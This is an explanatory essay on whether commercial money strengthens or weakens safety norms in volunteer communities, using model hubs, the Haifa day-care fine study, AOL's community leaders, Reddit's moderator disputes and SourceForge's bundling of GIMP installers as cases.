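# What happens to safety norms when a volunteer AI ecosystem becomes commercial

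## Volunteer AI communities, their safety norms and the ways money arrives

A volunteer ecosystem in artificial intelligence (AI) is a community whose software, models or moderation come mostly from unpaid hobbyists and academics. Such communities built much of what people now call open AI. Their members wrote software libraries, trained and adapted models, answered newcomers' questions, tested each other's work and developed habits for limiting harm. Many of these communities have since commercialised, meaning that their work or platform has started to depend on revenue, investors or a corporate owner. People disagree about how commercialisation affects those habits. Much of the evidence comes from outside AI, because web forums and open-source software went through the same change years earlier.

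### The communities and what they share

Some of the communities are research groups that publish tools or models. One is EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trains language models. Another is the group behind scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) discusses, among other topics, scikit-learn's mix of public and private funding.

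Others are looser groups that meet on the chat service Discord. Image generation began largely this way, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025). In early 2021, OpenAI introduced an image generator, DALL·E, and released CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Hobbyists then tried to build an open equivalent of DALL·E and shared early versions on social media and Discord, mostly for making art.

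Model hubs are websites where users upload, find and download AI models. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Civitai, which specialises in image generation, held about 231,000 models when Wagner and Cetinic collected their data in January 2025. Companies run both hubs, so neither was ever strictly a volunteer organisation. The volunteers are the users who supply most of the models and often the reviews, reports and advice.

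A trained model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The term is weaker than "open source". Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 language model under a licence that requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and the head of the Open Source Initiative objected when Meta called the model open source. The important property for safety is that people can download the model, because the publisher cannot then recall the copies or watch what people do with them.

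A fine-tuned model is an existing model that somebody has adapted by further training. The usual shortcut is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on that adjusts their effect. For example, one layer of a model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. A LoRA can represent a change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. A hobbyist can train that many on a home computer, and the resulting file is small enough to share easily. About 221,000 of the models in Wagner and Cetinic's data were add-ons, and fewer than 10,000 could generate images by themselves.

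People then build further models from the adapted ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, reconstructs the family trees that link fine-tuned models to their parents and finds long, sprawling lineages. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 7% of downloads there go to models at least two rounds of adaptation away from the original. The first developer's precautions, such as cleaning the training data or attaching a warning, therefore depend on strangers who adapt the model later. Wagner and Cetinic argue that cleaning the huge datasets behind base models does little about add-ons, because users train those on small datasets of their own, which they mostly do not disclose.

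### Norms, practices and enforcement

A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how to limit harm. The sociologist James Coleman defined norms more exactly, saying that a norm about an action exists when other people, and not the person acting, hold the socially recognised right to control it. On a model hub, that would mean an uploader could not decide alone whether a file is safe enough to share, because others feel entitled to object and the uploader accepts their right to do so.

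A safety practice is what people do to meet the norm, such as scanning files before they go online. Enforcement is what happens to someone who ignores the norm. In Coleman's account, enforcement can be external, such as a ban or a public rebuke, or internal, such as guilt in someone who has internalized the norm.

The three do not always occur together. A company may keep scanning files long after its users have stopped caring why, and a community may firmly believe in careful documentation that nobody has time to write. Money can also affect each separately, for example by paying for more scanning while weakening the sense that everyone is responsible for it. Six kinds of safety norm recur in volunteer technology communities.

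| Kind | The expectation | Typical practice | Typical enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Abusive or illegal material should not stay up | Members read reports and delete posts | Bans |
| Secure code and files | Shared code should not harm whoever runs it | Code review, scanning of uploads | Maintainers refuse the change, hosts remove the file |
| Release decisions | Developers should think about misuse before they publish a model | Delay, partial release, open debate | Criticism from peers |
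| Use restrictions | Some uses of a shared model are off limits | A Responsible AI licence, which permits reuse but forbids listed harmful uses; gating, which makes users identify themselves or accept terms before a download | Legal threats, removal from the hub |
| Documentation | Users should know a model's data and limits | A model card, the document published with a model | Complaints, reminders from the hub |
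| Independent evaluation | Whoever measures a model should have no stake in the score | Public tests with published methods | Loss of credibility |

Volunteers mostly enforce safety norms through social means that require few resources. This works best in a group small enough for members to know one another's names, but groups often outgrow that size at about the time investors become interested.

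### How the money comes in, and what companies want

Communities that have become young companies raise venture funding from investors, who buy a share and expect it to become worth much more within some years. In image generation, according to Wagner and Cetinic, the popularity of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022 as the first open base model of its kind, marked a shift from community work towards investor-funded business. Platforms can also earn income by selling subscriptions or extra services to their users, as Civitai does. They then need a payment processor, a company that handles card payments for a website and can refuse to serve it.

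Corporate sponsorship is milder than acquisition, at least on paper, because the community or a foundation keeps formal control. A sponsor may pay its employees to work on a shared project, give money or computing time, or donate its own software. An acquisition changes who has the final say. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and the US Justice Department is examining the purchase, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

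The most direct evidence on why companies put money into volunteer AI communities concerns sponsorship, and comes from *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024). Osborne studied 43 AI software projects donated between 2018 and 2022 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Nearly all the donors were companies. He read their pitches from before the donations and their blog posts from afterwards, sent the maintainers a questionnaire, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

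All 16 maintainers who answered the questionnaire rated attracting new contributors as important. Fewer said the same of wider adoption of the software (88%), the foundation's support services (87%), open governance (81%), the company's reputation (75%), faster development (69%) and influence over industry standards (63%). One maintainer told Osborne that his company expected to "benefit from a community helping us achieve our own goals". Idealism also played a part, and several of the developers who had decided to donate talked about giving something back. Developers had made the decision in 38% of the answers and managers in 44%.

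Osborne, who worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, had only sixteen answers, and they recorded what companies said they wanted at one moment. He also warns against applying the results to AI models without further study, though he expects reputation, adoption, cost and standards to matter there as well. His final list of motives does not include limiting harm, and the nearest entry is better software quality. If the list is roughly right, a safety practice will do well under a sponsor when it also helps with something else the sponsor wants, such as outside contributors or a good reputation.

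Volunteers have some leverage over sponsors that need contributors. Earlier research that Osborne reviews found that volunteers tend to accept companies in a project on condition that the companies respect its norms, and that many hesitate to work for free for a single firm. This leverage shrinks as company staff take over the work. In OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project with its own foundation, about 10% of the participating companies account for 80% of the code changes.

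### Why norms might weaken

One reason to expect decline is crowding out, the weakening of a social or moral motive when someone attaches a payment or fine to the same act. The best-known demonstration is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children, and the contract mentioned no penalty.

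For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The fine was small but noticeable compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The other four centres served as a control group, with no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

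Late pick-ups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week each before the fine to about 16 while it was in force, and averaged nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the control centres, they gradually fell from 10 a week to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot choose between them from their data. The first is that parents learned something from the fine. They had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. Once the fine was introduced, they knew that the worst outcome was 10 shekels, and they still knew it after the fine was withdrawn. The second explanation is about norms, and it is the one people usually mean by crowding out. Before the fine, a teacher who stayed late was doing a kindness, which decent people do not exploit. Afterwards she was providing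 a service with a price, and parents could buy as much of it as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", to account for the last four weeks, when the fine was no longer in force.

The two explanations raise different concerns about a model hub. If the information explanation is right, a company that replaces vague disapproval with a published scale of penalties may show uploaders how little they risk. The norm explanation suggests that unpaid contributors, such as moderators, may start to see their work as labour that somebody ought to pay for once they learn that the company earns money from the forum. Under both explanations, removing the money would not restore the old behaviour.

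The day-care fine fell on the people who caused the trouble, whereas commercial money in an AI community usually goes to the platform or to some of those who keep order on it. A second experiment by the same researchers is closer to the AI case in that respect. They paid four groups 60 shekels each to come and answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. One group got nothing more, and the others got an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer. The group with the smallest bonus did worst, even below the group that was offered no bonus, so token rewards for volunteers may be worse than no reward.

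The effect of the day-care fine may be fragile. In later online surveys by other researchers, respondents said that a fine would make them come late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine was removed. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than four months of counted pick-ups, but the surveys are a reason not to assume that crowding out always happens. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

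The other argument for decline is that the platform's owners need to earn back what they have spent. The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow gave the best-known version in *Tiktok's enshittification*, published in Pluralistic in January 2023. A platform first treats its users well, often at a loss that investors cover. Once the users cannot easily leave, it shifts the benefits to business customers such as sellers and advertisers. Once those businesses depend on it too, it takes the value for its shareholders. Doctorow's main example is Amazon, which sold goods below cost for years, then drew in outside sellers on good terms, and by his account now takes more than 45% of their sale prices. Managers go along because they prefer quick returns to a product that lasts.

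A year later, Doctorow (2024) explained the timing in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story*. He argues that technology executives had always been tempted to degrade their products, but were held back by competitors, regulators, users who could modify or work around the product, and employees who could refuse. In his account, all four constraints have weakened. The argument is useful because it gives conditions under which the decline should not happen. A hub for open-weight models meets some of them better than Amazon does, since users can copy the models and host them elsewhere, although the models' audience, reviews and download counts are harder to move.

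Doctorow's evidence is mostly about money and search results. Michigan Public's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* (2025) reports that his later book cites research showing that the first result of an Amazon search costs on average 29% more than the best one. Applying his argument to safety norms is a natural extension of it. Moderators and reviewers cost money, and some of what they remove brings in visitors, so a company under pressure to show a return can save money by employing fewer of them and earn money from the content they would have removed.

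The two arguments also predict different timing. In Haifa, the number of late parents settled at its new level within about a month. Doctorow argues that a platform has good reason to behave well while it is still attracting users, and that the damage comes years later, when they have nowhere else to go. If a hub's safety practices look healthy two years after its first investment, that is some evidence against crowding out but almost none against Doctorow's argument.

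### Why norms might strengthen

Commercial money could instead strengthen safety norms, because volunteers can have little time to maintain them. Most of the maintainers who responded to Osborne valued a foundation's support services, and those he interviewed said they had little time for such work alongside their jobs. They mentioned marketing and outreach, but security review and moderation also depend on volunteers' spare time. A company can pay someone to review security and moderate during working hours, and can hire a replacement if that person loses interest.

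Customers may insist that a company open its code, but nobody can put that kind of pressure on a volunteer community on Discord. Two maintainers of Kedro, a data-science tool that came out of a consultancy, told Osborne that clients had asked what would happen to the software if the team disappeared. One of them suspected that senior management had agreed to open the code only because of this pressure.

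Legal liability works in a similar way. Suing a pseudonymous collective achieves little because it has few assets and sometimes no address. A company has assets, an address and investors who dislike lawsuits. Doctorow's own list of restraints includes the fear of regulators, which supports this side of the argument where companies still fear them. Liability can also push a company towards the cheapest defence, such as writing terms of service that put all responsibility on the uploader and changing nothing else.

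Reputation, which three-quarters of Osborne's respondents rated as important, gives a company a motive to avoid scandal. That motive applies only to harms that outsiders can see, and it is stronger for a company that sells to banks than for one that sells to anonymous hobbyists. Acquirers also promise improvement, as when Huang wrote that Nvidia's engineering and infrastructure could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, at Hugging Face. Buyers can be expected to make such promises when they announce a deal, so the promises are weak evidence until somebody can compare the platform before and after the acquisition.

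### Outcomes, and the trouble with causes

Norms are hard to observe directly, so the outcomes below describe practices. A practice is kept if people continue it with about the same scope and force, whoever pays for it. It becomes formal when someone writes it into a policy, contract, software or job description, which can strengthen it or leave it with little effect. It is weakened if it covers fewer cases or if violations more often go without consequence. It is dropped if it stops and nothing replaces it. It is restored if it returns after being weakened or dropped, and it then matters whether the same company, a new owner, a payment processor or volunteers who had moved elsewhere brought it back. A practice can have several of these outcomes in turn, and a company can formalize a rule and weaken it on the same day.

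It is much harder to show that money caused the outcome. The Haifa study had a baseline count, a randomly chosen group of centres that imposed the fine, a control group, and a final period without the fine. Investors instead pick communities that are already growing, and growth alone can overload a moderation system that a few friends run in their spare time. Communities that stayed small and unfunded might serve as a comparison, but they differ in size from the start, and many have closed without leaving records.

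New technology tends to arrive at the same time as money. Around the time Stable Diffusion drew in investors, programs with simple graphical interfaces appeared, and people with no technical background became able to train LoRAs. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of images on Civitai that the site classed as unsuitable for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Sexual images do not in themselves breach a safety norm, but the rise shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of money. Commercial pressure could explain it, but so could easier tools, the tastes of the internet subcultures that joined, or the fact that such images attract more likes.

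If a law on intimate images takes effect in the same year as a funding round, a platform may tighten its policy because of the law, not its investors. Companies also start to count and publish violations that volunteers handled in chat without recording, so a platform can appear to get worse only because it has begun to keep records.

Announced intentions need to be checked by comparing activity before and after a change. All of Osborne's respondents shared the aim of attracting outside contributors. Meta gave PyTorch, its widely used machine-learning framework, to a new foundation in 2022, and a study by Yue and Nagle, which Osborne discusses, found no net increase in activity afterwards. The total concealed changes in who contributed. Chip makers contributed more, Meta contributed significantly less, and companies that mainly use the software contributed about as much as before.

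For most communities, the evidence is the order of events and what the people in charge wrote at the time. If a practice was failing before the first investment, money did not start the decline, though it may have sped it up. The clearest cases include changes that a company makes within days of a payment processor's ultimatum and attributes to that ultimatum.

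## AOL and Reddit: volunteer moderators working for a company

Web forums relied on unpaid moderators long before model hubs existed. Two of the largest groups of these volunteers worked for companies: America Online (AOL), which sold internet access together with its own chat rooms and message boards, and the discussion site Reddit. Neither was a volunteer organisation that investors later took over, but both changed how they earned money, and this affected the rewards, tools and freedom of the volunteers who enforced their rules.

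### AOL's Community Leader Program

In 1985, QuantumLink, the online service that became AOL, began using volunteer "guides" who worked from home. AOL formalised this arrangement as the Community Leader Program in the early 1990s. At its peak, the programme had about 14,000 volunteers, including about 350 teenagers.

Community leaders enforced AOL's terms of service, using accounts with special powers to restrict disruptive chat and hide offending posts. They also hosted chat rooms, looked after file libraries, taught online classes and answered customers' questions. Some wrote forum content in AOL's own scripting language, according to the media scholar Hector Postigo in *Emerging Sources of Labor on the Internet* (2003).

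Much of the volunteer work at AOL looked like a job. New leaders went through three months of training, worked at least four hours a week, filed timecards and wrote detailed reports on their shifts. In return they got free access to AOL. While AOL charged by the hour, this saved heavy users hundreds of dollars a month, according to Priceonomics.

In 1995, Postigo writes, AOL announced that it would replace its hourly charge of $3 to $6 with a flat monthly fee of $15.95. AOL expected many more members, and "a wave of concern swept through" the volunteers who would have to look after them. The volunteers' reward, a free account, also lost most of its value. Someone who worked the minimum of four hours a week, or about 17 hours a month, now saved roughly 92 cents per hour worked.

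The flat fee also changed how AOL profited from volunteer moderation. When members paid by the hour, a lively, well-kept chat room earned AOL more money the longer people stayed. Under the flat fee, extra hours brought in nothing, so good moderation made AOL money only if it persuaded people to keep subscribing.

### How volunteers came to see the work as labour

Postigo begins his explanation with the culture the volunteers came from, writing that "the early Internet community spirit" had shaped their relationship with AOL (quoted in Tedium, 2021). People expected to build and run online places for one another, as they had on the bulletin boards of the 1980s. Postigo then traces how the same activity came to seem like work to many of them. In *Documentation of AOL in mid-1990s*, historians discussing the surviving records with Dame-Griff pointed to a later article in which Postigo adds the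 US Department of Labor's interviews with the volunteers.

The timecards and shift reports must have made the comparison with employment hard to avoid. In 1999, managers announced at an online meeting of all community leaders that the volunteers would lose their free accounts and get a discount instead. This resembles crowding out, except that AOL had rewarded its volunteers from the start and was now cutting the reward.

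In early 1999, seven volunteers asked the Department of Labor to investigate whether AOL owed them wages (Terranova, *Free Labor*, 2003). Salon's *Must AOL pay "community leaders"?* (1999) describes Observers.net, a website where hundreds of former volunteers and employees exchanged complaints and kept up old friendships. Knowing each other from running the forums helped them organise against the company.

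In May 1999 two former community leaders, Kelly Hallissey and Brian Williams, filed a class action, *Hallissey v. America Online*. They argued that the volunteers had worked as employees and were owed pay under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. The training, timecards and compulsory hours supported their case. The free accounts did too, because the Department of Labor considers whether volunteers receive benefits, work full-time or displace regular staff.

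AOL responded by making the volunteers look less like employees. By 2000 nearly all of them had lost the right to edit content, and they no longer provided customer service or technical support. In many forums supervisors also became less strict about paperwork and shifts. The volunteers' remaining work was mostly watching over chat rooms and message boards, so their safety work outlasted most of their other duties.

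The Department of Labor closed its inquiry in 2001 without reaching a conclusion. AOL kept the programme going for four more years, then told the volunteers in late May 2005 that it would end on June 8. AOL offered them a year of free service. Some carried on unofficially in the communities they had looked after. In 2008 the court allowed the lawsuit to proceed as a class action, and in 2010 the two sides settled for $15 million without resolving whether the volunteers had legally been employees.

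The causes of the closure are hard to separate. The lawsuit made volunteers a legal risk, but AOL was also losing members and turning to advertising, and had less reason to invest in forums. The narrowing of volunteers' duties is easier to explain. The immediate pressure came from employment law, since the change began during the inquiry and removed the features that a labour inspector would look for, although commercial decisions had helped cause the dispute.

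Terranova treats the AOL volunteers as an example of "free labor", the donated work that gave online businesses much of their content. *From Terranova to Terra Firma* criticises that reading and questions a related claim by the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri that modern labour "functions outside measure". AOL's timecards support the paper on this point, since the company had measured its volunteers' hours all along.

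### What Reddit's moderators do, and what it would cost

Reddit consists of more than 100,000 active communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. The moderators write local rules, remove posts and decide who may take part, within limits the company sets. This gives them more independence than AOL's community leaders had, and Reddit does not ask them to file timecards.

Researchers therefore had to reconstruct moderators' hours. To do this, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, used moderator logs, which are private records of each action, who took it and when. Their companion paper, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), found that counting publicly visible actions, the usual method, drastically underestimates the work.

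The researchers obtained logs from 126 communities, 84 of which already published them through a bot. They also invited 400 randomly chosen communities, and 36 agreed. Six more joined through moderators they shared with those 36. Excluding bots, the logs contained more than 800,000 actions by over 900 people.

A log shows only when an action ended. When a moderator's successive actions were no more than 60 seconds apart, the researchers took the gap as the duration of the later action. For an isolated action, or the first in a series, they used that moderator's median time for that type of action. They then used a statistical model to extend the result to the whole site, and estimated at least 466 hours of moderation a day in 2020.

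They priced those hours using the rates freelance content moderators charged on Upwork, a job marketplace. The median for the 31 freelancers based in the United States was $20 an hour. At that rate, the work was worth about $3.4 million a year, or 3% of Reddit's revenue in 2019. The median across all 160 freelancers they found was $10, which would halve the total. In the Philippines, where many American platforms employ moderators, the median was $6.

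The hours are a lower bound because the logs leave out time spent answering messages from users and discussing difficult cases with other moderators. The sample was not random, but it was broadly similar to the wider population of about 21,500 active moderators on public measures of activity.

Reddit's revenue in 2023 was $804 million, so it could probably afford the true cost even if that were several times higher. The moderators' leverage must therefore have come largely from other sources, such as their knowledge of their communities and the difficulty of replacing them all at once. The work was also spread very unevenly. The median moderator in the sample spent 10 seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest tenth did 68% of the total. If that pattern held across the site, about 2,150 people did two-thirds of the recorded work, and losing their goodwill would matter far out of proportion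 to their number.

### The end of free access in 2023

Many moderators depended on software that Reddit had not written. In 2008 the company introduced a free application programming interface (API), which let other programs read the site and act on it. Outside developers used it to build moderation bots, as well as mobile apps such as Apollo, whose developer claimed about 900,000 daily users. Reddit did not release an official app under its own name until 2016. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) notes that many moderators preferred the outside apps because they included tools missing from the official one.

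On April 18, 2023, Reddit, which was considering a stock-market listing, announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API. Fortune (2023) reported that Reddit wanted to stop large technology companies from training chatbots on its users' conversations for free. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that access would remain free for developers of moderation tools and for academic researchers.

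The price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests, above a free allowance of 100 requests a minute for programs that identified themselves. Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, calculated that he might have to pay $20 million a year and announced that he would shut the app down. Reddit exempted non-commercial apps designed for accessibility, and two apps popular with blind users, RedReader and Dystopia, could continue.

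The exemption for moderation tools did not cover the apps that moderators mostly used on phones. These were general-purpose apps with good moderation features, and their developers had to pay. Jim Salter, a technology writer who moderated a subreddit, said he did not know "anyone at all" who used a separate app just to moderate. The moderators of r/Blind, a community for blind people, said they could no longer moderate on mobile devices. According to Fortune (2023), the moderators of r/music and some other communities said they could not do their work with the official app's tools.

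### The protest and the company's response

Moderators went on strike by closing their communities to the public. Almost 7,000 subreddits went private on June 12, according to *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), which describes an experiment that was running on Reddit at the time. Fortune (2023) reported that nearly 9,000 closed over the whole week and that more than 4,000 were still closed that Friday. The communities that closed were less than a tenth of Reddit's active communities, but some had tens of millions of subscribers.

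Huffman told reporters that protest was important but would change nothing, because "we made a business decision that we're not negotiating on" (Fortune, 2023). Reddit said that supporting the outside apps cost too much and that it needed to become a self-sustaining business. The company's own explanation leaves little doubt that money was behind the change.

Some moderators used safety labels as a bargaining tool by marking their communities "not safe for work", which disrupted advertising there. Reddit warned that it could replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and then replaced some, including moderators of large subreddits. On July 21 it took over r/malefashionadvice, where moderators had been encouraging members to move to other services. A company account became the only moderator of several subreddits while Reddit advertised for new volunteers.

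One of these was r/AccidentalRenaissance, where people post photographs that happen to resemble Renaissance paintings. A moderator told the news site Ars Technica that new moderators would have to deal with "the worst photos they could imagine", including child sexual abuse material. The old team had included people trained in art history who could recognise what belonged there. Reddit could not transfer the team's judgement, or its experience of what people tried to post, to any replacements.

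### The closure announced in 2026

The outside tools that survived 2023 faced a second change in August 2026, when Reddit presented a set of moderation tools centred on Rules Hub, which uses a large language model to decide whether a post breaks a community's rule. According to The Next Web (2026), Rules Hub and related systems will eventually take over enforcement from Automod, an older tool that moderators set up themselves. Android Authority reported that more than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub, but that Reddit did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

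At that point Reddit still said it would "continue to support limited public API access", in a developer post quoted in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). Less than two months later, on September 30, it told developers that public access would end. Under its schedule, Reddit stopped taking new requests for access after October 31, 2026. From January 12, 2027, it will start removing apps that have not registered or responded to the company, and in March it will end access for all remaining users. After that, outside programs must run on Devvit, Reddit's own developer platform, or operate under a written agreement with the company.

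Reddit also said it would switch off its RSS feeds on November 13. The feeds let people follow new posts without logging in. Reddit blamed "large-scale scraping and automated abuse" and promised moderators an app that would instead forward alerts to the chat services Discord and Slack. People who used the feeds to follow communities they did not moderate got no replacement.

Scraping burdens websites, but Reddit also has a commercial interest in restricting it. Reddit had signed agreements worth more than $200 million over three years to sell its data to AI developers, and these customers have less reason to pay if others can collect the same posts for free. Either motive would lead to the same policy, and the announcement does not show how much each contributed.

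More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move to Devvit by the end of September (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). Reddit offered $1,000 for each eligible app that completed the move. Its $1 million fund could cover about 1,000 apps, or 7% of those registered. The payment is small for rewriting a tool that somebody has maintained for years, though simple bots may need little work.

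New communities and those that have never used Automod also lose the ability to remove, filter or approve posts with it. They have to rely on Rules Hub and another built-in system instead. Some moderators replied that losing Automod would lead to more bans. One wrote that RSS was "the only way I find out about posts" in some communities.

### What Reddit's moderators kept and lost

Volunteers still run Reddit's communities, write rules and decide individual cases. Reddit has not had to replace them with a large paid workforce, and the site grew from about 73 million daily users in 2023 to 130 million in 2026. The strong claim that commercialisation destroys volunteer moderation is therefore false, at least for the first three years after the dispute.

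The best measurements of the aftermath come from *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025), which followed 9,125 people who had posted in the forums of six outside apps. On average, 22% fewer of them were active each day from August to November 2023 than from February to May. Their comments fell by 16%. On June 30, just before the apps stopped working, 331 of them made their last comment, compared with about six on a normal day. Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45%.

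The study had no comparison group, and any set of people chosen because they were active at some point will shrink with time. It also inferred who used the apps from who posted in the apps' forums. Still, the spike on June 30 is too sharp to be ordinary turnover. The spike made no visible difference to the site as a whole. In the ten subreddits most popular with these users, an average of 127,200 people commented each day before the shutdown and 126,725 after it.

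This result shows how active the forums were but very little about how safe they were. A forum can stay just as busy while moderators take longer to remove abuse or miss more of it. To measure this, researchers would need moderator logs from the same communities before and after July 2023, ideally with a sample of hand-checked posts. There seems to be no published study of this kind. So there is good evidence that volunteer moderation survived, but only weak evidence on whether it still works as well.

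The loss of tools is clearer. In 2023 moderators lost mobile apps that many of them relied on. From 2027 they will keep their bots only if somebody rebuilds them on Reddit's platform or reaches an agreement with Reddit. Some of the replacements may be better, and a community with no programmers may welcome Rules Hub. But Reddit will control the software volunteers use to enforce their own rules, and can change it without their consent.

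Trust is harder to measure, but some moderators showed how they felt about the company by doing less work for it. The moderators of r/IAmA, where well-known people answer questions from the public, stayed on but stopped inviting guests because they no longer wanted to do this extra work for the company. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* describes a wider decline in the training and support that platforms give volunteer moderators, and in some cases open hostility towards them.

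The protest also showed how little bargaining power the moderators had. They could close communities, but Reddit could reopen them and appoint new teams, and most users had nowhere comparable to go. Lemmy, a network of volunteer-run forums, grew from about 1,400 active users to nearly 69,000 between June and July 2023, then fell to around 32,000 over the following months. Even at its peak, it was tiny beside Reddit. In Doctorow's argument, a platform can worsen its terms only once users depend on it in this way.

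Volunteers did better at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which was sold for $1.8 billion in 2021. Its moderators went on strike in 2023 because the company had forbidden them to remove AI-generated posts. After negotiations, the company agreed to let them. Stack Overflow could change this content rule without giving up a new source of income, whereas Reddit's moderators were asking Reddit to give up part of the business it was building.

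## SourceForge and GitHub: code hosts under commercial owners

Reddit could overrule its moderators in 2023 partly because they had nowhere comparable to go. Programmers who share open-source software have usually had a choice of websites to host it, and their files are easy to copy. Two of the largest sites, SourceForge and GitHub, have been businesses from the start, and both have been sold. Their histories give some idea of how much users' freedom to leave restrains an owner.

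### What a code host does, and why people trusted one

A code host is a website that stores a project's source code and a record of every change to it. Most also provide bug tracking, discussion and downloads. SourceForge, which the company VA Software launched in 1999, was one of the first to do all this for free. In *The Canary in the Coal Mine*, Tamburri, Blincoe and colleagues (2020) quote a SourceForge team member as saying that they had hoped for 1,000 projects in the first year and got them in the first month.

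One of SourceForge's best-known projects was GIMP, a free image editor. Jernej Simončič started building GIMP's Windows installers in 2002 and moved them to SourceForge a few years later because, he recalled, nobody else had comparable infrastructure.

Anyone could read GIMP's source code, but most Windows users could not turn it into a working program. They downloaded an installer, trusting the volunteer to have built it honestly from the published code and the host to pass it on unchanged. A careful user could check that the host had not changed the file by comparing checksums, short codes that are calculated from a file and change if it does, but everyone else relied on SourceForge's reputation.

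### DevShare and GIMP's departure

Advertising was one of SourceForge's main sources of income from its early days. Its revenue rose from $6 million in 2006 to $23 million in 2009 as it concentrated on advertisements, according to Libre Arts' *Anatomy of SourceForge/GIMP controversy* (2015). Some of the advertisements imitated download buttons, and people who clicked them got a different program, often one that showed more advertisements or took over their browser's search.

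In 2012 Dice Holdings, which ran job websites, bought SourceForge and the technology news site Slashdot. Luu (2015), in *Slashdot and Sourceforge*, quotes Dice's earnings report for 2013, in which the company reported falling advertising revenue, expected no improvement and wrote off $13.5 million of the value of the two sites' parent business. SourceForge's bundling programme, DevShare, dates from July 2013, although Luu believes that bundling started shortly after the write-off. The falling revenue is therefore a likelier motive than the write-off.

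Through DevShare, SourceForge offered projects a share of the income if they let it add advertising software to their downloads. Users who downloaded a participating program received a small SourceForge installer. It offered them other companies' software, which they could decline, and then installed the program they wanted.

Volunteers had helped create the demand for this. A member of SourceForge's team told Tamburri and colleagues that the bigger projects wanted some kind of revenue sharing. FileZilla, a file-transfer program, joined early, and its developer defended the bundled installer as "intentional" and free of spyware, as How-To Geek reported. Other developers objected at once. In August 2013, Gluster's opinion piece *How far the once mighty SourceForge has fallen…* urged them to leave if they wanted to keep their integrity.

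Under a separate arrangement, SourceForge had at first paid GIMP's team to link to the GIMP downloads it hosted. The team gave up that income in 2013 as complaints about fake buttons accumulated, and Simončič says it specifically declined the bundled offers. On November 5 the team announced that it was moving the installers to its own server and called the bundling the tipping point.

SourceForge replied nine days later that only three of its more than 300,000 projects were in the pilot. It promised that "we will NEVER bundle offers with any project without the developers consent", according to FOSS Force (2013). GIMP's team left copies of its installers on the old page because many websites still linked to them and the risk seemed low after SourceForge's assurances, according to GIMP's *SourceForge, What the…?* (2015).

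### The dispute over abandoned pages

By May 2015 SourceForge had taken control of that page from Simončič and was wrapping GIMP's installer in advertising offers. Libre Arts reports that he wrote to the company on May 16 and asked it to remove the project. Ten days later, Simončič (2015) told GIMP's mailing list in *Sourceforge downloads* that he had received no reply. SourceForge contacted him on May 30 and said his request had never arrived.

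SourceForge had meanwhile defended itself in *GIMP-Win project wasn’t hijacked, just abandoned* (2015), which argued that the page had been inactive for more than 18 months and that the company had turned it into a mirror, meaning a copy of a project hosted elsewhere. A commenter, Adrian Likins, had checked the download and found that the page listed a 91.1-megabyte installer, but the link delivered a file of about 730 kilobytes with a different checksum.

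SourceForge stopped the offers on GIMP's page on May 27 and later described them as a two-day test. But Simončič had already objected to offers "forced on the users of my installer" in a message of May 16, which is hard to reconcile with that description. That date comes from Libre Arts, whose writer disclosed an affiliation with GIMP.

GIMP's licence allows anyone to repackage the program, so SourceForge may well have acted legally. In *Interview with Roberto Galoppini of SourceForge*, the manager in charge of its community team apologised for "a big mistake". He said the company had added offers to five mirrored projects, and conceded that licences permit things the community does not accept. The community's limit is a norm in Coleman's sense, since developers claimed a say over how others distributed their work even though the licence gave them none.

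Outsiders also imposed penalties. uBlock Origin, a widely used ad blocker, began blocking all of SourceForge, and Google marked some of its project pages as malicious. In June SourceForge promised to bundle offers only with projects that had agreed, and it removed its existing mirrors. This was less than GIMP (2015) had requested in a statement at the end of May, which asked SourceForge to let any project delete its page permanently, prevent altered copies and redirect visitors to its new address. Even if SourceForge promised all this, GIMP's team expected the promises to become worthless when the management next changed.

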